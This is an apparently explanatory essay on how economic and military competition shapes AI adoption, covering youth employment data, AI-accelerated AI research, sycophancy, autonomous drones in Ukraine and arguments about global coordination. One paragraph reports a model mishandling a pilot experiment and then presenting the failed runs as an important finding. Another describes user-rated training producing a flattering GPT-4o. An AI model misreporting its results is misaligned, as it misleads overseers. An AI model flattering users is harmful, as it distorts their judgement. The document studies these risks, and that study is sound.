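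Far fewer firms gain much from AI. Only 31 percent of the French users had already seen productivity gains, and 38 percent of firms said their main obstacle was a lack of uses for it. In McKinsey's surveys, too, fewer than half of companies report AI having any effect on their operating profit.

The competitive argument also depends on firms with AI taking customers from firms without it, most obviously by charging less. The French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and moderate job losses, but they don't expect to cut their prices significantly, according to Genre and Parpais. A firm that saves money with AI but charges the same as before puts little pressure on its rivals.

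Firms that use AI heavily also don't seem to be growing faster than other firms. In *Generative AI*, an article the Banque de France published in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between French firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Employment is an imperfect measure of growth, because a firm could double its sales with AI without hiring anyone.

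### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of lost work is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into fifths. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026.

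| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is at 89 percent of its old level. If it had grown as it did in the other jobs, it would be at 110 percent. It is therefore 19 percent below that, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. A weak economy would presumably have hurt young people in both kinds of job, and a slump in the exposed jobs should have hurt older workers too.

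Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not where users mostly get its help with their own work. Pay has not visibly changed.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already moved apart at times before 2022, and national surveys show a smaller difference. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and allowing for education halves the fall to 9 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. However, education may itself be part of the explanation, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people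 learn from textbooks.

Bergeaud and colleagues found a similar pattern in France, with permanent hiring of young people falling more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with more of the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum compared firms instead of occupations, using data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. According to a summary by AI World, junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment there kept growing.

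Statistics Canada's evidence is weaker. It found no broad sign that AI had substantially cut hiring, and young people's hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause other than AI.

The fall in entry-level hiring has mainly meant that some people never got a job offer, which is not yet displacement. Young Americans in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose them, and terminations in France fell too. Many of the people who weren't hired seem to have found other work. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, leaving total employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 only 2 percent lower. Employers may also be putting off hiring until they know what AI can do for them.

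But an occupation can disappear even if no one is dismissed. Suppose a firm has 40 translators who each stay for 40 years, and it hires one a year to replace the one who retires. If it stops hiring, it will lose one translator a year until none are left. Researchers will have to check whether the gap keeps widening and whether it reaches older workers to tell a pause in hiring from the start of displacement.

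### How much work still needs people

In Hendrycks's scenario, people eventually stop checking an AI's work. Most work is still far from that point. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of these two models' work.

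In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled a supervisor who read only the conclusion.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard. Even a high-scoring model may save little labour as long as a person has to read all its output to find the faults.

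When a model does pass a test, work can change suddenly. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own daily work. AI agents have also improved at a wider range of freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the index was launched, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects as well as a paid professional. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent.

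Epoch AI's staff could go back to making their own charts tomorrow, so giving up a task isn't the same as losing control. But going back gets harder once people dislike working without AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in February that more software developers were refusing to join an experiment in which they had to do some tasks without AI. They didn't want to work that way even for $50 an hour. METR had cut the pay from $150, which probably discouraged some people as well.

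### AI that helps build AI

AI developers have strong reasons to use AI in their own research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated in spring 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold, the faster one would have 74 percent of their combined revenue after a year. Growth like this can't last long, but while it does, a developer can lose its position quickly.

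METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The redactions are still good evidence of how strongly developers feel the competition.

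In Ely and Szentes's market, machines spread by using their output to make more machines. The closest present case is AI models that help to build their successors. At Anthropic, models write code for the next model, which is then better at writing code for the one after it, and sales of each model help pay for more computers. This cycle can speed up even if no model has the goal of producing successors. But a new model isn't a copy of the one that helped to build it, and people still decide which models to train, how much to spend on them and which to release. In Boudry's terms this is still breeding, because people do the selecting, even though models now do much of the development work.

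Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubled progress implies a far larger change in researchers' work. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from using more computing power in training and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.
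2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour needed keeps growing.

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra arrives at a speed-up of around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

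Anthropic's code output suggests a smaller figure. METR (2026) calculated in July that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, they are 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times as productive. In the equations above, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3. The calculation leaves out any help with tasks other than coding and assumes that the new code is as good as the old.

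Other explanations attribute less of the acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computers used for experiments. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy more computers to test them on. In one model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. Quadrupling both makes progress four times as fast, while quadrupling labour alone makes it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. If so, a shortage of computers could slow the cycle considerably.

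The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic may just have caught up. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have been the cause, and Anthropic's models may have had the same boost a year later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies to sceptics that unreleased models rule out a single leap in ability followed by a return to the old pace. But nostalgebraist proposes a single change of pace, which those models don't rule out. The next year or two should help show whether AI is the main cause. If it is, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve, whereas the effect of a new training method should level off.

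In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer racing against competitors may recognise such a threshold only after crossing it.

### What customers select for

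Customers mostly pay for AI that does useful work. Anthropic earns much of its money from programmers and businesses, who can often check whether code runs. In this part of the market, selection favours competence and reliability, as Boudry and Friederich would expect.

People asking for advice tend to like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In terms of the Price equation, flattery and use have a positive covariance.

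One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the resulting version praised foolish plans and encouraged people's anger and doubts. Users in a trial had liked it, and OpenAI released it although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. After a public outcry, the company withdrew the update within days.

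Both sides of the dispute over domestication can cite this case. Customers' ratings had favoured a harmful trait that nobody wanted, but the flattery was so extreme that people noticed, and the developer removed it. A model that flattered people only slightly more than its predecessor might have stayed in use, much as machines that make a few extra copies go undetected in Ely and Szentes's market.

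Users' attachment can also keep a model in use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. The company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Hendrycks had predicted that people would hesitate to drop an AI they depend on, and here the dependence was emotional. GPT-4o did nothing to bring about its return except talk to people in a way they liked. Attachment delayed the model's removal by about six months, but OpenAI still decided which models to run. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

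### Whether rivalry rewards alignment

Some people expect competition to make AI safer, because a model that ignores instructions or deletes a customer's files is a bad product. Even developers who cared only about profit would then work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. There is good evidence for this. In 2022 OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers, a method that grew out of alignment research. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method also helped make ChatGPT a success.

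Training on user ratings made GPT-4o flatter its users. Ratings reward a model for seeming to do what people want, which is usually, but not always, close to doing it. Customers also have little reason to reject a model for harm it does to others. For example, a firm that wants misleading advertisements will be happy with a model that writes them well.

Competition rewards developers for correcting faults that customers will soon notice, but gives them much less reason to look for rare or delayed ones, because a developer gains from an early release long before anyone discovers those faults. When revenue grows tenfold a year, delaying everything by one month leaves it about 17 percent lower at any later date. An extra month of testing would therefore have to prevent a very expensive failure to pay for itself.

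### How the predictions have fared

The prediction about traits has held up best. Developers keep and copy the traits that customers reward, which so far include competence at least as much as flattery. The prediction that people would take a smaller part in work is coming true in some fields, most clearly in AI research, but has so far failed in most others because the models still make too many mistakes to go unchecked.

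There is little sign that ordinary firms with AI are driving out those without it, but this may only be because it is early. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly. Comparing the sales of heavy and light users over several years would be a better test of whether AI helps firms drive out rivals than comparing their staff numbers.

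Current data cannot show whether machines would gain an advantage over humanity as a whole. People own the firms and the models, so any advantage from AI still goes to some people over others.

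## Military competition and the transfer of decisions to machines

Governments have a stronger reason than firms to adopt whatever their rivals adopt, even if they dislike it, because the victor in a war may abolish the losing state. A government can tax the winners of economic competition to support households that lose their income to machines, but no higher government can do the same for a defeated state.

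The military argument is mainly about loss of control. Machines can react faster than people, factories can build them in large numbers, and no family mourns their loss. An army that waits for a person to approve every shot will lose engagements to one that doesn't. Each side therefore lets its machines make more of the decisions, although both would prefer to keep people in charge.

Political scientists call this kind of trap the security dilemma. When a state arms to defend itself, its rivals can't be sure it won't attack, so they arm too. All of them may end up less safe, even if none wanted a war.

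Suppose two rival states each face a 5 percent chance of disaster over the next decade if both keep people in charge of their weapons. If only one delegates control to machines, its own risk falls to 2 percent and its rival's rises to 30. If both delegate, accidents and rapid escalation leave each with a risk of 10 percent. Whatever its rival does, each state is safer if it delegates, but if both do, each faces twice the risk it would if neither had. But if a state that delegated alone faced a 6 percent risk because its machines were unreliable, neither would want to delegate first.

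Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that delegating military decisions to AI also leads to more delegation. AI speeds up fighting, so people have less time to understand what is happening and armies need more AI. One of their examples is a series of simulated dogfights in 2020, in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulation gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which it wouldn't have in a real battle.

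### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether combat pushes armies towards autonomous weapons. Drones account for more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). But pilots still flew most of the drones in June, according to *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026).

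A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, watching video from its camera. Jammers drown out the signal with radio noise, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes small add-on computers that take over for the last few hundred metres. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which the pilot selected a moving car, waited for the system to lock on, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew itself to the car. Jamming the radio link can't stop such a drone after it locks on, because the drone no longer needs the link.

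Autonomous navigation seems to make drone strikes much more successful. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by a Washington think tank, puts the success rate at about 10 to 20 percent without it and 70 to 80 percent with it. Destroying a target often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom have products to sell. Litnarovych's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones and they're already winning* reports that one manufacturer claims a smaller improvement, two- to fourfold, for its own module. Even a twofold improvement would be hard for an army at war to turn down.

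Armies can keep human pilots despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. These drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

But the cable is heavy, and it catches on trees. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to $2,500, roughly seven times the price of a basic radio-controlled drone. Keeping a person in control to the end therefore costs more and works in fewer places.

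The use of autonomous guidance has clearly grown, though published figures don't show what share of strikes depends on it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to medium-range ones in 2026.

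In three months of 2026, Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, medium-range weapons that can detect and track targets by themselves, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, so at that rate Hornets would make up less than 2 percent of the total. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence sets a goal of putting AI on every drone at the front.

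Russia is moving the same way. In May 2025, Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Sanctions haven't stopped Russia from getting the parts. More than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

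### Steering, choosing and starting wars

"Autonomy" covers several decisions, and the evidence from Ukraine is mostly about the least important one.

| Decision | Time available | Who makes it now |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a drone onto its target | Seconds | Often software |
| Choosing the target | Seconds to hours | Usually a person, often with suggestions from software |
| Planning an operation | Hours to months | Commanders, with growing help from software |
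| Starting a war | Days to years | Political leaders |

Software that steers a drone towards a truck that a pilot picked has no more control over the war than a homing torpedo, which navies have used since 1943. The hit rates of such drones in Ukraine therefore don't prove that people are losing control of warfare.

Software is taking a larger part in choosing targets. An operator flies some long-range drones to the target area, where onboard systems take over and look for military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes an interceptor that shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone in June. The process was 95 percent automated from launch to destruction, and the operator clicked once.

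Ukraine's defence ministry says that a person always makes the final decision, but a click is enough to satisfy that rule. Suppose a pilot used to spend ten minutes on each target and now only has to approve it, which takes ten seconds. She can approve 360 targets an hour instead of attacking six, but she can't give each one much thought. The army could keep the rule indefinitely while pilots came to exercise almost no judgement.

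Software also determines what commanders see. One Ukrainian system finds 70 percent of the enemy equipment in drone video, taking about two seconds per item. Kostiuk and colleagues write that such tools have cut the time between observation and decision from days to minutes. A commander who works this quickly chooses mainly among targets that the software has found.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, told Hunder he wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. Ukraine keeps a person involved in combat decisions, but Tsvok said AI could eventually outpace people. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

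Technical limits still hold back the transfer of decisions to machines. In February, Kostiuk and colleagues judged that poor communications and reliability made small teams of people and machines more practical than autonomous swarms. But such limits can disappear quickly. An earlier Euromaidan Press article, *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, reported that AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. By the spring of 2026, according to Axe, they were striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly.

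### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two strongest military powers, are buying autonomous weapons although neither is at war. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines by August 2025 to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, but it delivered only hundreds on time. The Pentagon has since started a programme of about $1 billion to buy more than 300,000 small attack drones. China publishes much less about its spending, but at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots.

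Replicator fits the security dilemma well, because its officials justified it by pointing to what China already had. But its delays show that a government can feel this pressure and still move slowly. Buying drones is also weak evidence that machines will make the decisions, since people can pilot many of them.

### Rules that keep people in charge

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, which Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An officer who understands a weapon and decides where and when to activate it may satisfy the directive. The Pentagon can also revise the directive at any time.

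International rules are weaker still, and no treaty specifically limiting autonomous weapons is in force. A group of government experts has discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017, and has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. In late 2025 more than 150 countries backed a General Assembly resolution urging the group to finish its work, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The group works by consensus, so either country can block a result.

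Nuclear weapons are the most important exception to the trend. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The statement isn't binding and nobody verifies compliance, but both countries have good reasons to keep to it. A mistake would be worst with nuclear weapons, and the pressure to delegate is weakest because missile submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack. A president who takes time to think doesn't lose the ability to strike back, whereas an air-defence crew that takes a minute to think may lose the power station it is guarding.

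The pressure to hand decisions to machines extends even to nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could respond, so in the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation. By most accounts, a few officers still had to take part. Leaders who keep the final decision may also depend on machines to detect an attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A leader with ten minutes to decide might not overrule a system that had always been right before.

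Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of a "flash war", in which automated defences on both sides respond to an error, and then to each other, before anyone can intervene. They compare it to the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading programs helped wipe out about a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Prices recovered the same day. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but rival armies have no authority that both would obey. People could therefore lose control of whether a war starts, even if no government ever gave a machine permission to start one.

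### Rulers and soldiers

The need for soldiers has also protected people against their own rulers. A government that needs millions of willing soldiers has to offer them something. In 1918, during the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War, after protesters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Military service made these reforms hard to refuse, though it wasn't the only reason for them.

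Soldiers can also disobey. When hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In August 2024 the Bangladeshi army decided not to fire on protesters, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country the next day. An army of obedient machines would have removed this protection in both cases. A ruler with such an army who also lived on taxes from AI companies, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, would not need citizens as soldiers or taxpayers.

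Ukraine has a strong incentive to replace soldiers with machines, but no army is close to doing so. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that Ukraine's forces are short of infantry and that machines increasingly hold the front line. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine carried out its first assault without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones, but people controlled all of them remotely. The armed forces still number about a million, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that units typically had only two or three ground robots for every 30 soldiers.

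Learning to fly a drone by hand takes long practice, but CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in between half an hour and a day. This helps a country that is short of soldiers. It also makes each soldier easier to replace, so a ruler facing a mutiny would need fewer loyal people and less time to train them.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that leaders may start wars more readily when their own soldiers won't die in them. Ukraine's use of machines can't test this claim, because Ukraine was invaded and didn't choose to fight. It uses them for a humane reason, to save its soldiers' lives. But the same machines could make it politically easier for a government that does have a choice to launch an attack.

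### Whether people still choose the goals

The main reply to the military argument is that delegating tactics to machines leaves people in charge of what matters. Generals have never aimed every rifle, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program steers a drone if a government decides whether to fight, what to fight for and when to stop. This accurately describes the war in Ukraine, where political leaders on both sides still set the aims.

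If Hendrycks is right that countries that resist delegating decisions to machines lose out, then competition limits which goals can last. A state may refuse to let machines kill without human approval, or spend its money on pensions instead of weapons. If either choice makes it lose wars, its goals disappear along with it. People would still be choosing, but only states with militarily useful goals would survive.

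Military selection, in the literal sense of conquerors eliminating states, is slow. Conquerors have permanently eliminated very few countries since 1945, such as South Vietnam, and nuclear weapons protect some states that might otherwise be weak. Democracies, monarchies and dictatorships have existed side by side for generations, so military competition evidently allows very different goals to persist.

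Competition can change states without destroying them. Molloy recounts that a Ukrainian expert identified Russian drones with fibre-optic cables on 7 March 2024, and that Ukraine had copied them a week later. Armies copy methods this quickly because they fear defeat. Adopting a method can mean giving up a value, as it would if a rival's success persuaded a government to stop requiring human approval. War also takes resources away from other goals. Ukraine spent about a third of its output on its armed forces in 2024, money it would much rather have spent on something else.

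The strength of this pressure depends partly on whether machines make conquest easier or harder, and so far they seem to have made it harder. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a zone 20 to 30 kilometres deep in which drones detect and attack anything that moves, which has made large armoured offensives unfeasible. If this defensive advantage lasts, a state could keep goals that its rivals consider wasteful without inviting conquest. It would still need drones to defend itself, though, so it would be less free to refuse machines than to choose its own goals.

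## Whether coordination could remove the pressure

A state that nobody can conquer may still fall behind its rivals year after year. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described two futures that such competition might produce if nobody restrained it. In both, minds keep getting more capable while everything people value disappears.

In one scenario, emulations rent skills instead of using their own. An emulation that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module, a part of a mind that works for many customers. Later it rents a module for language, then one to manage its money and personal life. An emulation that keeps doing its own arithmetic loses business to those that rent. Eventually the economy might consist entirely of modules and vast colonies of modules. It would be rich and technologically advanced, but nothing in it would be conscious, so nobody would benefit.

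In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. Nonstop repetitive work earns the most, so the minds that multiply are those that have given up humour, friendship, art and play.

Bostrom thinks it makes no moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he doesn't object to machines replacing biological people unless the machines feel nothing, or nothing worth feeling. In his scenarios, emulations that resemble us disappear too.

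### What the winners would be like

In biology, a "fitness landscape" is the relation between an organism's traits and its success at reproducing. Both scenarios assume a future fitness landscape in which consciousness or enjoyment is a handicap. Bostrom says we have no strong reason for or against this assumption.

A small difference in productivity could decide whether leisure survives competition. Suppose a group of emulations spends 10 percent of its working time on music and conversation. If this makes them 12 percent more productive in the remaining hours, they produce slightly more than rivals who never stop working, and selection spreads the habit. If it makes them only 8 percent more productive, they produce almost 3 percent less, and the habit dies out. When Hanson argued that breaks and affection would help emulations work, and Alexander replied that employers would engineer such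 things away, both were guessing about this tradeoff.

Modules might also work well only with other modules they were trained with, in which case whole minds of roughly human size could remain the most efficient. But Bostrom suspects that such minds may be best only under the limits of biological brains, which can't copy their parts or connect them to other brains.

People joke, dance and write poetry partly to show off qualities that others can't see directly, as a peacock does with its tail. That gives some reason to hope future minds will keep these habits, but Bostrom doubts they will. Much animal display serves to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce without them. An auditor could also inspect a mind and certify its abilities, so the mind wouldn't need to display them.

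### Bostrom's case for a singleton

If the landscape is unfavourable, people could try to stop joyless competitors from arising. Preventing copying errors would be easy, since a computer can compare each copy with the original. But minds would still change as they learn and combine with other modules, and only a completely static society could rule that out. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up their leisure, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them from the population.

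The alternative is to change the financial incentives. A government could tax the hiring of mental modules and subsidise minds that still do their own thinking and enjoy their lives. Bostrom doesn't expect private generosity to achieve this. A million people may all want conscious minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that her contribution will make no noticeable difference, so she spends the money on something else.

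A country that imposed such a tax alone would produce less than its rivals, and selection would act between countries instead of within them. Bostrom adds that a country that foresaw this might drop the tax before it had lost anything. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-maker that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere enforced.

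The conclusion depends on what losing a competition means. Bostrom says the losers could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive in the same numbers with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He considers even the second outcome a disaster, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported better lives. That view is reasonable, but someone who mainly wants humans to survive doesn't need a world government, because secure borders would be enough.

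### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi allows that world government, strong agreement among many parties, or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future. Bostrom already counts a stable alliance as a singleton, so Assadi's main addition is the defensive advantage.

World government would continue a long trend. Single cells gave rise to animals and then to animal societies, and human bands gave rise to cities and then to states. But no state has ruled the whole world. A world government might form if national governments gradually gave up their powers, or if one country grew so much faster economically than the others that it could conquer them. It might also come from a source nobody expects. Assadi points out that an observer in the year 600 who wondered which empire would unite the Middle East and North Africa would have studied the Persians and the Byzantines,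 and missed the rise of Islam.

A world government would also have to last. If it had a 1 percent chance of breaking up in each century, its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 37 percent.

Small groups can make and keep agreements without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved one over every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, and a man who found someone else in his spot knew who had cheated. Countries that agreed to limit AI would find it harder to tell whether another country had broken the agreement.

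Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula for the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the right-hand side is about 0.34. To be consistent, anyone who accepts those values and thinks nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future must give that future a probability of at least 34 percent. The probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives long enough for the question to arise. A 10 percent chance of earlier extinction would lower the minimum to about 30 percent.

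The formula does not determine which values are right. Assadi argues that ruling out an evolutionary future takes very confident beliefs, but moderate hopes can greatly reduce the lower bound on its probability. Someone who gives each condition a 60 percent chance of appearing if the others fail gets a lower bound of about 6 percent. An evolutionary future may also not need preventing, because the fitness landscape may happen to favour a world that people would have chosen anyway.

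The 34 percent figure is also not the chance that machines displace people. Competition could produce a world that nobody wanted but that is still full of humans, and a world government could decide to replace people with machines.

### What a defector gains

Suppose every country agrees to do without machine workers and one secretly breaks the agreement. In Hanson's growth model, its economy grows at 45 percent a year while the others grow at 4.3 percent, with both rates compounded continuously. If all the economies start at equal size, the defector's is about 8 times as large as each of the others after five years and about 59 times as large after ten.

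| Time since defection | Defector's economy compared with an abstainer's |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times as large |
| 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 2.3 times |
| 5 years | 7.7 times |
| 10 years | 59 times |

After five years, the defector's economy is nearly eight times the size of the abstainer's, although the abstainer's has grown by about a quarter. How quickly the others notice a violation therefore matters a great deal. If they notice within six months, they can still threaten the defector or catch up with it, but after ten years they probably can't do either.

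A small defector would need longer. A country with 5 percent of the world's output would take just over seven years to match all the others combined. It might never catch up, because machine workers need advanced chips, which only a few companies and countries can make. An agreement among those suppliers could therefore restrain countries that never signed it. It would not restrain a supplier that defected, though a government that feared losing control of the machines would be less tempted to defect.

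### What makes agreements hold

Countries are more likely to keep an agreement if they can check each other's compliance, can make binding commitments, and want similar things. AI could make each of these conditions easier or harder to meet.

Checking compliance is difficult partly because information that would reassure a rival often helps it too. Assadi gives the example of American nuclear forces, which deter an attack only if some of them would survive it. The United States can't easily prove that they would without revealing how to destroy them. A country that let foreign inspectors examine its AI models would likewise risk having them stolen. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Countries might one day use something similar to prove that a data centre had trained no forbidden model.

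But inspection software can be rigged. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write rigged code that experts would think was sound. The code was for a nuclear disarmament treaty and was supposed to confirm that an object was a real warhead before a country got credit for dismantling it. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material passed the test. AI systems could help inspectors find such tricks, but could also help governments invent better ones.

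Even perfect information doesn't solve the problem of commitment. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could save lives by giving that country 60 percent of the land instead of fighting. But the land would make it stronger still, and nothing would stop it from demanding the rest. Machine workers would make this problem worse, because the balance of power could change completely within a few years of a deal.

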